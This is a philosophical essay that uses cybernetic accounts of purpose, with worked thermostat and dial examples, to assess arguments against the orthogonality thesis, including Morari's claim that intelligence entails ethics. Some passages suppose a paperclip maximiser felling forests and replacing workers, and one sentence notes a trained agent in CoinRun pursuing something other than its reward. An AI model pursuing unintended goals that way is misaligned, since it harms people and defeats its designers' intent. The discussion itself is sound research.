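Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, began in the 1940s. Long before active inference, it treated the shivering body as a system that corrects its own errors. Its founders wanted a definition of purpose that would cover both a person reaching for a glass and a torpedo homing in on a ship, without mentioning life or consciousness. They defined purpose relationally, which gives critics of the orthogonality thesis an early version of premise (1), that an agent's relations to its environment constitute its final goals. The definition gives much less support to premise (2), that the same relations limit the agent's intelligence.

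### A final correlation with another object

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) set out to classify what things do without looking inside them. They count behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. They define a goal as an end state in which the object stands in "a definite correlation in time or in space" to some other object or event. The goal of a homing torpedo is therefore contact with a ship, and describing that goal requires mentioning the ship as well as the torpedo.

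"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) argues that only some machines are purposeful. A clock is made for a purpose, but its hands turn steadily without heading for any final condition. A roulette wheel is designed to be purposeless. A torpedo differs from both because it corrects its own course. When its sensors detect the ship to the left, the rudder turns it left, and the turn gets smaller as the error does. This is negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from a goal controls the behaviour so as to reduce that distance. Feedback that overcorrects can increase the error. The paper compares a machine that overshoots a moving light by more with each swing to patients with cerebellar disease, whose hands shake more widely as they bring a glass of water to their lips.

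Rosenblueth and colleagues also grade behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows whatever attracts it without predicting where that thing will move. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, and someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the target and the stone. In their view, the senses and internal organisation of an animal or machine limit how well it predicts, and they never suggest that its choice of goal does too. A cat may chase a ball of wool as skilfully as it chases a mouse, so their classification is compatible with the independence of intelligence and goals that Bostrom asserts.

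"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) holds that some signal from the goal has to direct purposeful behaviour at some time, even in a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for the snake to correct on the way. A machine that cannot detect light therefore cannot steer by feedback towards a lamp. This rules out some pairings of ability and goal, but only because the machine has too little ability, and Bostrom already allows such exceptions.

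Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to almost everything in this account. He noted that the paper never defines "correlation", a word that ordinarily covers any mutual relationship between two things. He also objected that it defines behaviour as any change of an object relative to its surroundings, so a motionless stone "behaves" whenever something moves past it. His most damaging example was a compass needle. If someone pushes it aside, it swings back to point north and so reaches a definite spatial correlation with another object. Taylor also doubted that anyone could pick out the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes, and he came to explain purpose by desires and beliefs instead. Any definition by correlation also has difficulty with goals whose object does not exist, such as finding the fountain of youth.

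Rosenblueth and Wiener, in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complained that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the 1943 paper. They defended their method with the example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, of a car following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a person or a mechanism is steering. Their answer about the compass was weaker. They called the needle's behaviour passive, but according to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) they also conceded that it seemed desirable to regard its return as purposeful. By that standard, almost anything that settles down after a disturbance has a goal.

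The 1990 essay defends feedback better than they did. The magnetic field alone determines where the needle comes to rest, whereas a feedback device compares an incoming signal with an internal reference value. In a thermostat, this reference is the set point, the temperature it tends to hold. A reading of 18°C turns the heater on if the set point is 20°C, but not if it is 15°C. The essay follows the control theorist William Powers in identifying the goal with this reference, which exists now, inside the mechanism. This means the needle is no longer a counterexample, but it also puts the goal back inside the agent, where defenders of orthogonality put it. The goal can then be changed without changing the rest of the mechanism, as when a user resets a thermostat.

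### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

Gerd Sommerhoff gave the most exact relational definition of goal-directedness in *Analytical Biology* (1950). He called the relation directive correlation. Take a goalkeeper facing a shot. The striker's kick affects where the ball will go and also, because the keeper is watching, how she dives. Write c for the kick, E(c) for the path of the ball and R(c) for her dive. Her dives are directively correlated with the ball's path, with respect to a save, if for all kicks c and c′ in some range

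R(c) together with E(c′) produces a save exactly when c = c′.

Each dive suits the shot that prompted it and would fail against the others. A keeper who always dives left saves some shots, but her dives do not vary with the kick, so they are not directively correlated with anything. The wider the range of kicks a keeper can match, the more strongly directed her behaviour is.

Because the definition concerns the match between action and circumstance, it allows the movements to vary. Sommerhoff observed that a rat that has learned where the food is in a maze will swim there if someone floods the maze. The rat uses its muscles differently than when it ran, but its action still suits the circumstances.

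On Sommerhoff's account, a goal is partly a relation to the world. If gusts of wind made shots impossible to read, the keeper would lose the correlation even if nothing in her had changed. His definition also comes closer than the 1943 one to supporting (2), because the range of conditions an agent can match is a fair measure of its skill and also helps to make the outcome its goal. But the outcome could be almost anything. A keeper bribed to push every shot out to an opponent needs the same kind of matching as one who pushes it out to a team-mate.

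The definition gives an odd result for unskilled agents. A goalkeeper who always dives too late seems to be trying to make saves, yet her behavior shows no directive correlation with respect to them. The same problem arises with a thermostat in a cold house, a case simple enough to calculate.

### A set point out of reach

Suppose that a house loses heat each hour at 0.1 times the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and that its heater can add at most 2 degrees an hour. If T is the temperature indoors, T_out the temperature outdoors and h the heating, then

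rate of change of T = h − 0.1 × (T − T_out), with h between 0 and 2.

With the heater full on, the house stops warming when it is 20 degrees warmer than the air outside, because it then loses 2 degrees an hour, as much as the heater adds. If it is 0 degrees outside, the heater can't warm the house above 20. A house that starts at 0 reaches 12.6 degrees after ten hours and 17.3 after twenty, and keeps approaching 20. The heater would have to add 2.5 degrees an hour to hold the house at 25, so a thermostat set to 25 keeps the heater on all the time and the house never reaches that temperature. The table gives the temperature at which the house settles for three set points.

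| Outdoors | Ceiling | Set point 18 | Set point 25 | Set point 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 30 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| 15 | 35 | 18 | 25 | 35 |

It is natural to describe the middle thermostat as pursuing 25 degrees even when it is freezing outside. In that weather, it does exactly what a thermostat set to 35 does, and the two differ only in what they would do on a milder day. A relational definition can allow for this by counting conditions that do not currently hold, but then today's weather does not determine which goal the thermostat has.

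The heater and the weather limit which temperatures the thermostat can achieve, but its owner can still choose any set point. Orthogonality is a claim about which goals an agent can have, and even the strong reading allows for goals that are hard or impossible to reach. The 20-degree ceiling is therefore not evidence against the free combination of intelligence and goals.

A poor thermometer would restrict a thermostat's possible goals more. If the thermometer could not register anything above 22 degrees, thermostats set to 25 and 35 would both keep the heater on whatever the conditions, and it is hard to see how either could be aiming at one temperature rather than the other. The critics are therefore right that what a system can detect partly determines which goals it can have. But a better thermometer removes the restriction, so this gives no reason to expect more capable systems to have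 fewer possible goals.

### Ashby on survival and variety

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby connected feedback with survival. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he used the term "essential variables" for quantities that must stay within limits for an animal to survive, such as body temperature and blood sugar. Animals don't choose these limits, so staying within them may be a goal that cannot be set arbitrarily.

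Ashby used a machine called the homeostat to demonstrate how a system might learn to protect such variables. Asaro recounts in *An historical essay on cybernetics* that Ashby built it in 1947 from four interconnected units, which together searched for a pattern of currents that could resist outside disturbances. Each unit carried a pivoted magnet. When a magnet swung too far, a switch changed that unit's electrical settings to another of 25 arbitrary combinations, repeating this until the magnets stayed within bounds. The four switches gave the machine 25⁴ = 390,625 arrangements to search.

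If no swing had counted as too large, the homeostat's switches would never have moved and it would never have adapted. This supports a modest form of (2), that a system that learns by trial and error needs some standard of failure. But Ashby chose the standard, and the same search method could work with a different one. An animal's limits are less arbitrary because it dies outside them, but adaptive systems in general need not have limits of that kind.

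His law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), concerns how many different disturbances a regulator can cope with. Imagine a dial with six positions, numbered 0 to 5. An opponent moves the pointer to any position, and a player who can see it may then turn it forward by 0, 2 or 4 steps, going from 5 round to 0. She would like it always to end in the same place. She cannot manage this, because an even number of steps never takes the pointer from an odd position to an even one. The best she can do is confine it to two positions, such as 0 and 1. In general, if there are D disturbances and R responses, and no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, the number of outcomes O satisfies

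O ≥ D / R.

Here the player can reduce the number of outcomes to 6/3 = 2 at best. Ashby wrote that "only variety can destroy variety", and if she could turn the dial by any number of steps, she could reduce the number of outcomes to one.

The law limits how narrowly the player can confine the outcome, but it hardly limits which outcome she gets. With three possible turns, she can keep the pointer to positions 0 and 1, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5. With six, she can bring it to any single position, so having more possible turns widens the range of goals she can achieve.

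### Good regulators and their models

Roger Conant and Ashby claimed in the title of a 1970 paper that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but they proved something weaker. They called a regulator good if it makes outcomes as predictable as possible, and showed that the simplest such regulator responds in one fixed way to each state of the system. For the player at the dial, that is a rule such as "from 3, turn 4". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the result does not cover unnecessarily complex regulators. If the player could also turn the dial backwards, she might toss a coin to choose between four steps forward and two steps back. Both end in the same place, so she would do just as well without a fixed rule. Researchers in artificial life have also built many agents that perform tasks with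 no apparent model.

Virgo and colleagues therefore change what counts as having a model. They describe the agent and its environment as two machines that affect each other at every step. An observer picks out a "good set" of combined states, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25°C. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a regulating set, a non-empty collection of states that the two machines never leave once in it. They prove that an observer can then interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. These beliefs only rule states of the environment in or out, without assigning them probabilities.

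For each internal state of the agent, the observer can interpret the agent as believing that the environment is in one of the states the regulating set pairs with that internal state. This belief is never false, because the machines never leave the regulating set.

A model in this sense may be trivial. Suppose the heater in the cold house jams on at full power while it is 0 degrees outside. If the house starts between 19 and 20 degrees, it will stay there, so the jammed heater is a good regulator for the range from 19 to 25. It has only one state, and its only "belief" is that the house is between 19 and 20 degrees. This is how Virgo and colleagues explain the agents that seem to have no model. Their theorem also covers an agent that regulates its own internal state, as an animal does, though the model is still of the environment.

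Neither theorem determines what an agent wants. Conant and Ashby require only that outcomes be predictable, so by their standard a player who always brings the dial to 0 does as well as one who always brings it to 5. In the 2025 version, the observer has to supply the good set before the theorem applies, and Virgo and colleagues do not expect that set to be a physical property of the system. The same model can also serve opposite goals, as when a tenant who wants a warm house and a vandal who wants its pipes to freeze use the same equation for heat loss.

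A critic might answer that the 2025 theorem does connect goals with models. The observer reads the agent's beliefs off a regulating set that lies inside the good set, so a change of goal can require a change of beliefs. This is the sort of common source that (2) needs. But the theorem concerns only the minimum an agent must model to achieve a given goal. The vandal may know far more about the house than he needs to, and an agent with a detailed model of nearly everything could use it to pursue very different goals.

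### Morari's argument from control to ethics

*Intelligence Entails Ethics* (Morari, 2026) draws on this tradition to argue that a paperclip maximiser is a logical contradiction. Morari defines intelligence as the capacity to pursue goals effectively through adaptive action in complex environments. He cites requisite variety, but his argument relies mainly on the need for an accurate model. He says that a system can control the world only as well as it represents it, and that an accurate representation of a complex world must include the system itself and its dependence on everything else. He concludes that a system that represents this dependence will be concerned for the integrity of what it depends on, and he calls this concern ethical cognition.

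The claim about representation goes further than either good regulator theorem, since even a jammed heater can control a temperature. Still, an agent able to outwit all of humanity would plausibly need a detailed model of the world that includes itself. But Morari describes the concern as "accurate self-interested reasoning" and as an extension of instrumental convergence, because the system cannot preserve itself while destroying what it depends on. That makes the concern an instrumental goal, and the orthogonality thesis is about final goals. A farmer may keep his pigs in excellent health until the day he sends them to slaughter. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser that protects the oceans because its factories need cooling water still has paperclips as its only final goal.

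Morari replies that a system's dependence on its environment can never end. He thinks many physical processes, such as turbulence and evolution, can't be predicted except by letting them run, so no system can replace its whole environment with something it fully controls. But a system could always depend on something outside itself without depending on people or forests. Sunlight and iron ore might be enough. Control also often doesn't require prediction. For example, a thermostat holds a room at 18 degrees without forecasting the weather.

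Requisite variety can even count against his conclusion, because an agent that cannot match the variety of its surroundings may find it easier to remove it. The player with three turns could bring the dial to 0 every time if she could stop her opponent from using the odd positions. Farmers do something similar when they replace a meadow with a single crop and spray whatever else grows there.

Morari also considers a system that knows what is ethical but fails to act on it. He compares it to a smoker who knows that smoking kills, and attributes the failure to poor integration between knowledge and action, which greater intelligence would repair. This diagnosis is reasonable for a smoker who wants to live. But an agent that wants only paperclips is not failing to act on anything it knows when it fells a forest to make them, and better integration would make it pursue paperclips more consistently.

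Any very large task has to be broken into subgoals, and Morari argues that these will conflict, as a company's departments do over cost and quality. He holds that the mechanisms for settling such conflicts amount to ethics. Yet a company can settle them by choosing the most profitable option, without considering the interests of anyone outside it. Morari also predicts that ruthless executives eventually bring their organisations down, citing Enron, WeWork and Theranos. Three famous collapses don't show how many ruthless executives succeed. An agent that could replace its workers would also depend less on their goodwill than an executive does.

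Morari recognizes that his conclusion may concern only instrumental value. He suggests that the boundary between a sufficiently intelligent system and its environment would stop being fundamental, so it would make no sense to ask whether the system values the environment for its own sake, but he leaves this to later work. Without that step, his argument gives capable agents good reasons to protect what they need, but those reasons are compatible with almost any final goal.

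### The equilibrium problem

Taylor's compass needle raised a doubt about premise (1), because a definition that counts every settling object as having a goal does not explain what goals are. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem. He criticises an approach that identifies goal-directed systems by two signs, which the philosopher Ernest Nagel described. Their behaviour is plastic, meaning that they can reach the same state by different routes or from different starting points. It is also persistent, meaning that they adjust when something threatens to push them away from that state. For example, a mammal's body keeps its blood at about 90 per cent water because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. But marbles and pendulums, which have no goals, behave similarly. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any side and rolls back if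 someone flicks it, and a pendulum returns to rest after a gust of wind.

If every system that settles into a state had that state as its goal, nearly every process would have a goal, and the concept would no longer distinguish anything. Faulty systems would also be assigned the wrong goals, since a thermostat stuck at 5 degrees would count as aiming at 5. Another suggestion is that a system has a goal only if people are interested in the result. Bedau objects that undiscovered organisms have goals that interest nobody, and that caring whether a marble reaches the bottom of a bowl does not give the marble a goal.

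Nagel hoped to exclude the pendulum by requiring a certain kind of complexity. Bedau works through five versions of the requirement.

| Proposed condition | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system. | A pendulum on a rubber band that changes length with the temperature passes. |
| At least two independent forces restore the state. | A steel pendulum with a magnet beneath it passes. |
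| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated. | The kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds only to the water in the blood. |
| The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring forces. | Most genuine goal-directed systems fail, because they keep the two in balance. |
| The forces are independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about. | The marble passes, because breaking the bowl destroys the balance. |

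Nagel illustrated the last condition with the Watt governor, whose spinning arms regulate the speed of a steam engine. Disconnecting the governor stops the spread of its arms from depending on the engine's speed, so the balance between them comes from how the parts are connected and not from the laws of nature alone. Bedau replies that a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl also depends on such an arrangement, because it needs the bowl.

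The internal reference value that Powers emphasised seems to work better, since neither a marble nor a pendulum compares anything with a standard. But in a machine, the user sets the reference value, which raises the question of whose goal it is. Nahas (2025) argues in *Organisms as Agents* that cybernetic accounts cannot explain how an organism has purposes of its own, because they model organisms on artefacts, which get their purposes from outside.

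Bedau traces the equilibrium problem to attempts to define goals in value-free terms. A mammal benefits from having the right amount of water in its blood, but a pendulum does not benefit from hanging straight down. Appealing to value therefore distinguishes the cases that the other conditions could not. Adding a magnet or breaking a bowl does not change whether anything benefits.

How this affects the orthogonality thesis depends on who has to benefit. If the result must be good for the system itself, a thermostat has no goal of its own, and a paperclip maximiser may have none either unless paperclips benefit it. That would threaten the possibility reading, because most arbitrary goals would do nothing for the agents that had them. But people often pursue things that do them no good, and a parent may knowingly die to save a child. A plausible condition has to allow for such cases, and the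 more exceptions it allows, the fewer goals it rules out. If the result only has to be good for somebody, a designer who benefits from paperclips is enough, and a very wide range of goals becomes possible again. Anyone who requires a benefit to the system itself also has to explain what makes things good or bad for it. According to Sachs's *Naturalized Teleology* (2022), Hans Jonas complained in 1952 that cybernetics could not explain this because it had no concept of need.

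## Whether a goal lies in the agent, the environment or the observer's description

Theories of feedback differ on where a thermostat's goal lies. Powers took it to be a reference value inside the mechanism, Rosenblueth and colleagues a correlation with some outside object, and Virgo and colleagues a set of states that an observer picks out. Philosophers of purpose disagree in similar ways. Internalists hold that a goal is a representation inside the agent that guides what it does. Externalists hold that the agent's direction comes from its surroundings, and interpreters hold that goals belong to an observer's description. Premise (1) of the critics' argument, that relations between agent and environment constitute goals, fits externalism best.

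### The cat at the empty mousehole

Missing objects cause trouble for definitions by correlation in ordinary cases too, as the philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959. A cat crouching at a mousehole is waiting for a mouse even if the mouse left last week.

Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, explains why the cybernetic account of goals is hard to repair. Theorists in this tradition ascribe a goal to a kind of system after watching such systems succeed, which leaves out systems that always fail. If they stop requiring success, too many goals fit the same behaviour, since a cat might crouch in the same way whether it wanted a bird or something else.

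An internalist can answer that the cat stays at the hole because it has an inner representation of a mouse. A representation can be of something that does not exist, just as a map can show an imaginary island. This answer also fits the orthogonality thesis, because a designer could presumably replace a representation of mice with one of paperclips.

But a pattern of nerve cells does not look like a mouse, so something has to make it represent mice. Many philosophers appeal to its connections with actual mice, in the cat's own past or its ancestors'. A thought experiment that Hilary Putnam published in 1975 suggests that such connections are part of what makes a state represent what it does. Putnam imagined a distant planet where the liquid in lakes and taps looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. A thirsty woman on Earth has a duplicate there who matches her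 in every internal respect that seems relevant. If Putnam's argument extends to desires, she wants water and her duplicate wants the other liquid. Even a goal in the head would then consist partly in a relation to the surroundings, as premise (1) requires. But the two women are equally clever, so the example does not support premise (2), that the same relations limit intelligence.

The cybernetic tradition's own reply is that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared. This condition is hard to state correctly. A nervous cat might flee at the first movement in the hole, even though it was waiting for a mouse. Adding "unless something interferes with the pursuit of its goal" avoids the counterexample but relies on the word "goal", which the condition was supposed to explain. Tugby finds that the obvious formulations either have counterexamples or are empty. Philosophers had similar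 trouble defining fragility as a tendency to break when dropped, because a fragile vase would survive a drop if it were packed well enough. Tugby explores the idea that goal-directedness is a real power of a system that no such conditional can replace.

This comparison counts somewhat against (1). Explaining fragility involves mentioning knocks and falls, but a vase is fragile because of its own structure. Tugby notes that cybernetic theorists likewise treated goal-directedness as a property that a system currently has because of its internal organisation. A definition of a goal can therefore mention the environment even if the goal is not a relation to it.

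### Direction from outside

Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, claim that "guidance always comes from the outside". They call its source a field, a larger physical structure that surrounds the thing it guides, such as sunlight or the earth's magnetism. Young sunflowers' genes and growth mechanisms let them turn from east to west during the day, but this daily movement stops in a greenhouse with a fixed lamp. A torpedo that a current has dragged off course returns to its path only if it is still within range of the sound from its target.

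They argue that a thing needs information about where its target is to correct its path from wherever it has strayed, and that its internal parts do not supply this information by themselves. They apply the argument even to genes, which some biologists treat as a program for building the body. A developing spine needs guidance that operates at the scale of the whole spine, and they think physical or chemical gradients across the embryo provide it. Relying on genes alone would be like sending out self-driving cars without maps or satellite navigation, with every turn programmed in advance for every possible trip.

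Agents that act against their surroundings are harder to explain in this way. Babcock and McShea discuss an organism that moves towards light in one phase of its development and away from it in another, after a gene changes state. The light is the same in both phases, so it cannot explain why the goal changes. *Field goals*, a conference abstract on the same theory, gives the example of a car that satellite signals guide to a waypoint. But two cars side by side can receive the same signals and drive to different towns. The surroundings often determine which way an agent must turn to reach its goal, but they do not determine the goal itself.

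Babcock and McShea answer that the organism contains two goal-directed systems. Light guides its movement, and a larger field in the developing body probably guides the genetic switch. The ecological setting shaped the species through natural selection, which explains where the goal came from but not what it consists in. Babcock and McShea recognise goal-directed behaviour by its persistence and plasticity, and an identical organism that came together by accident would avoid light just as persistently and from just as many starting points.

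Babcock and McShea would say that a hunger striker resists the smell of bread and her family's pleading because of her intention. They count this intention as a field too, because it surrounds the rapid flow of conscious thought and keeps bringing it back to the same theme. Her intention is therefore external to her thinking but internal to her. Although they are externalists, Babcock and McShea take this picture from Hume, so for human goals they accept the division between reasoning and desire that Humean defenders of orthogonality rely on.

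The theory's proponents say that it only reports a regularity in how goal-directed things work and does not define goal-directedness. Read this way, the theory is plausible. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) calls it compatible with mechanistic explanation, since a beetle could not leave a dung pile without its visual system and motor controls. But a regularity in how agents reach their goals does not limit which goals they can have.

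### Goals as an observer's description

Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, the biologists who introduced the concept of autopoiesis, denied in the 1970s that living systems have purposes, though Varela later changed his mind. They argued that an organism's behaviour follows from its present structure and what happens to it, and that observers speak of purpose only when they relate the behaviour to a wider context.

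The cyberneticist Gordon Pask gave observers a smaller role. In a 1969 paper on extending the meaning of "goal", he distinguished "taciturn" systems, whose goals an observer has to discover or stipulate, from systems that share a language with the observer. A person can state her own goals, correct someone who has misread them and agree to new ones. A thermostat can do none of this, but what a person says about her goals is also behaviour that an observer has to interpret, and some of it may be false.

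Daniel Dennett's version is the most influential. Someone who takes the "physical stance" predicts a system from its material make-up and the laws of nature. Someone who takes the "intentional stance" treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. People do this when they play against a chess computer. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires amounts to being a system whose behaviour an observer can reliably predict with this strategy. He did not think the description was arbitrary, because an observer who refused to use it would miss patterns that really exist.

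McGregor, timorl and Virgo formalise part of this idea in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) and give the proofs in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). Their observer knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs but nothing about its internal workings. She looks for an imaginary environment and a definition of success for which no other behaviour would be more likely to succeed at least once. If she finds them, she can consistently say that the system believes it is in that environment and wants that success.

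An observer can always find a goal for which a system's behaviour is optimal. If nothing a system does affects its chance of success, every behaviour is equally good, so even a rock behaves optimally. For any deterministic system, there is also an environment in which its behaviour is the only optimal one. For a musical box, this could be an environment where a single wrong note permanently rules out success. A machine that chooses notes at random cannot be uniquely optimal, because if mixing several behaviours is optimal, each of them is optimal by itself. This kind of description can therefore uniquely specify all deterministic systems and no others.

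This result makes it hard to tell agents from other things by their behaviour alone. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a stricter test, in which the observer must also match the system's internal states with beliefs and show that the system acts optimally given those beliefs. McGregor and colleagues admit that an observer learns little by crediting a machine with the belief that it must do exactly what it does. Their framework cannot yet rank attributions, and they suspect that a ranking will have to account for an agent's limited resources.

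In this framework, the observer attributes a goal and an environment together and cannot easily separate them. This resembles (1), except that the environment is the one the observer says the system believes in. The theory leaves out the real environment, which may be nothing like it. A goal that depends on an observer's choice of description is relative to the observer, but that does not make it a relation between the agent and its surroundings.

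The framework also connects goals with beliefs. Suppose a castaway needs to get at least one message out and has just used a radio that works with probability 0.9. She cannot tell whether the message went out. A second message could get through by radio only if the radio works, and by flare only if it is broken. She should fire the flare, because if the radio works she has already succeeded. An observer who saw only this second attempt might conclude that she believes the radio is broken, although she thinks it probably works. McGregor and colleagues call this kind of belief updating "value-laden", because the observer attributes beliefs as if the agent had not yet succeeded. An agent's beliefs then seem to depend on what it wants. But they show that, for agents with unlimited resources, the observer can redescribe the goal so that only the first success counts, and the attributed beliefs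 then update in the ordinary way.

### Perfect, perverse and indifferent planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour leaves goals undetermined in another way if the agent may be irrational. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p. R gives a number for each action in each situation, and p turns a reward function into a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. One example is a driver who always stops at red lights and goes at green ones.

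| Planner | Reward for obeying the light | Reward for disobeying it | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Obeys |
| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Obeys |
| Indifferent: follows a fixed rule whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Obeys |

The perfect planner wants to obey the lights and does. The perverse planner would rather disobey them but always does the opposite of what it wants, and the indifferent one wants nothing. The minus signs work for any planner. If the negative of a planner is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), then

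−p(−R) = p(R),

so reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged.

Further observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. Even an observer who knew everything Scheffler's cat would do if mice or birds appeared could not tell what it wants without also assuming something about how well it plans.

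Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the perverse and indifferent ones if complexity is measured as Armstrong and Mindermann measure it, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. A program can derive the policy from any matching pair of planner and reward in one short step, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A program can also build each pair in the table from the policy in a few short steps, so these pairs are about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing the signs in a sensible explanation also barely lengthens it.

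They argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a real person should be more complex, because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is. Their results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, and what makes a language reasonable is an open question.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's is-ought problem, with behaviour as the "is" and a person's reward function as the "ought". Because people often agree when they infer one another's goals, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people did not learn these assumptions from observation alone.

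A critic could use this to argue against orthogonality. An observer who says that the driver wants to obey the lights implies that she plans well, while one who says that she wants to disobey them implies that she plans terribly. Goals and intelligence would then be two parts of a single description. And if something counts as a goal only when it fits the assumptions that observers share, the strangest goals might be impossible by definition.

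A planner and a reward function constrain each other only while the behaviour is held fixed. Armstrong and Mindermann let every planner operate on every reward function, so their framework includes a perfect planner for each goal. The framework assumes that goals and planning combine freely, so it is not evidence that they do. The assumptions people share about goals do not seem to rule out paperclips as a goal. If a machine bought steel, bribed inspectors and rebuilt its paperclip factory after every fire, most people would say that it wanted paperclips.

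Internalists will suggest looking inside the agent. This would help to identify the indifferent planner, because following a fixed rule and comparing options are different processes. It helps less to distinguish maximizing a reward from minimizing its negative. A program that chooses the lowest number from a list of costs computes the same thing as the perverse driver, yet nobody calls it perverse. The numbers are costs because the program chooses low ones. For a perfectly consistent agent, the two descriptions seem to differ only in name. People are harder cases, because they sometimes act against their goals and sometimes only seem to.

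### Where the agent ends

Reinforcement learning seems to put goals outside the agent, because in the standard set-up the environment returns a reward after the agent acts. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* draws the agent's boundary at the limit of its absolute control. A battery gauge that produces a robot's reward therefore belongs to the environment, even if it is inside the robot's casing, because the robot cannot simply decide what the gauge shows. An engineer who counts the gauge as part of the robot moves the source of reward inside the agent without any physical change, so the source's official location is poor evidence for (1). A trained agent may also pursue something other than its reward, as one did in an experiment with the video game CoinRun.

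Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, make goals relational by definition. For them, a goal is a set of states of the world that an agent wants to achieve by its own action, so a sunny day can be a wish but not a goal. Neither the agent nor the environment can define a goal alone. They then show how to express any reward function in terms of goals. Write c for the situation, a for the action, h(c) for the outcome that is the goal in that situation, and f(a) for the outcome of the action. The reward is

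r(c, a) = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² + e(c) + e′(a).

The first term is a penalty that grows with the distance between the two outcomes, and each of the other terms depends only on the situation or only on the action. When a robot reaches for a cup, h(c) is the cup's position and f(a) is where the robot's hand ends up. Any reward function can take this form, so requiring goals to be relational in this sense does not exclude any of them.

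Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that choices like the engineer's affect whether a system is an agent at all. On the account they start from, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its outputs to its inputs. They argue that checking each condition requires a prior decision, and they call these decisions together a reference frame:

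- A stick can count as part of the person who is using it or as part of her surroundings.
- Whether a system causes its own actions depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model.
- Whether a broken thermostat or a rolling rock has a goal depends on the principle by which the observer excludes trivial goals.
- A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

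Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and have not yet defined frames formally or proved the claim. In physics, a passenger can be at rest in the train's frame and moving in the platform's. Physicists have exact rules for converting one description into the other, and the train hits the buffers in both or in neither. Without similar rules for agency, it is hard to tell whether two frames that assign different goals describe the same fact in two ways or contradict each other. Virgo and colleagues take the sensible middle position that another observer may attribute different norms to the same system, but the patterns in its behaviour that make an attribution possible belong to the system.

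### Rewiring a controller

The rough test for constitutive dependence was to change an agent's relations while keeping its inside the same. This is easy to try with a simple controller, such as a box that reads a thermometer and sends out a current whenever the temperature is below 20 degrees. Suppose it is 10 degrees outside and the box is connected to the heater in the leaky house from the earlier thermostat example. The house then goes to about 20 degrees from any starting temperature and stays there.

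Now connect the same box to a cooler that removes 2 degrees an hour. As soon as the house is below 20 degrees, the box turns the cooler on and keeps it on. The house settles at the temperature T where the heat leaking in, at the same rate as before, balances the cooling:

−2 − 0.1 × (T − 10) = 0, so T = −10.

A house that starts at 25 degrees cools by itself to below 20, and then the cooler takes it down to −10 too. The box now tends towards a different temperature, although nothing inside it has changed. (1) seems to predict this.

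An internalist can reply that the box still aims at 20 degrees and that somebody has connected it wrongly. A cyclist whose handlebars turn the wheel the wrong way still wants to ride straight. It is also doubtful that −10 is a goal, since the cooler just runs at full power and would do the same if it had jammed. Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead one to expect this kind of dispute, because the box could be a good planner that wants the house cold or a perverse one that wants it at 20 degrees. The cyclist's surprise helps to show what she wanted, but there is no such evidence for the box, and 20 degrees seems to be its goal mainly because people usually connect such boxes to heaters.

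Dennett noted that a thermostat's mechanism, attached to different equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If the box reads a float instead of a thermometer and its current opens a valve, it keeps the water at a certain level as reliably as it kept the house at 20 degrees. This example avoids the internalist's reply, because nobody has connected the box wrongly and nothing inside it is about temperature or water in particular. It is good support for (1) if the box is the whole agent. But if the heater and the valve count as parts of the agent, the agent's inside has changed, and the example no longer supports (1).

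Even if the box is the whole agent, the example supports orthogonality more than it supports the critics. The same mechanism, working equally well, has one goal in the house and another at the tank, and an engineer can change the goal by changing the mechanism's relations to the world. The wiring also limits how well the mechanism serves a given goal, as a critic might point out, since the box cannot hold the house at 20 degrees using the cooler. But an engineer can choose the wiring to suit the goal. Adding a part that reverses the signal, for example, would let the box use the cooler to hold that temperature on a hot day.

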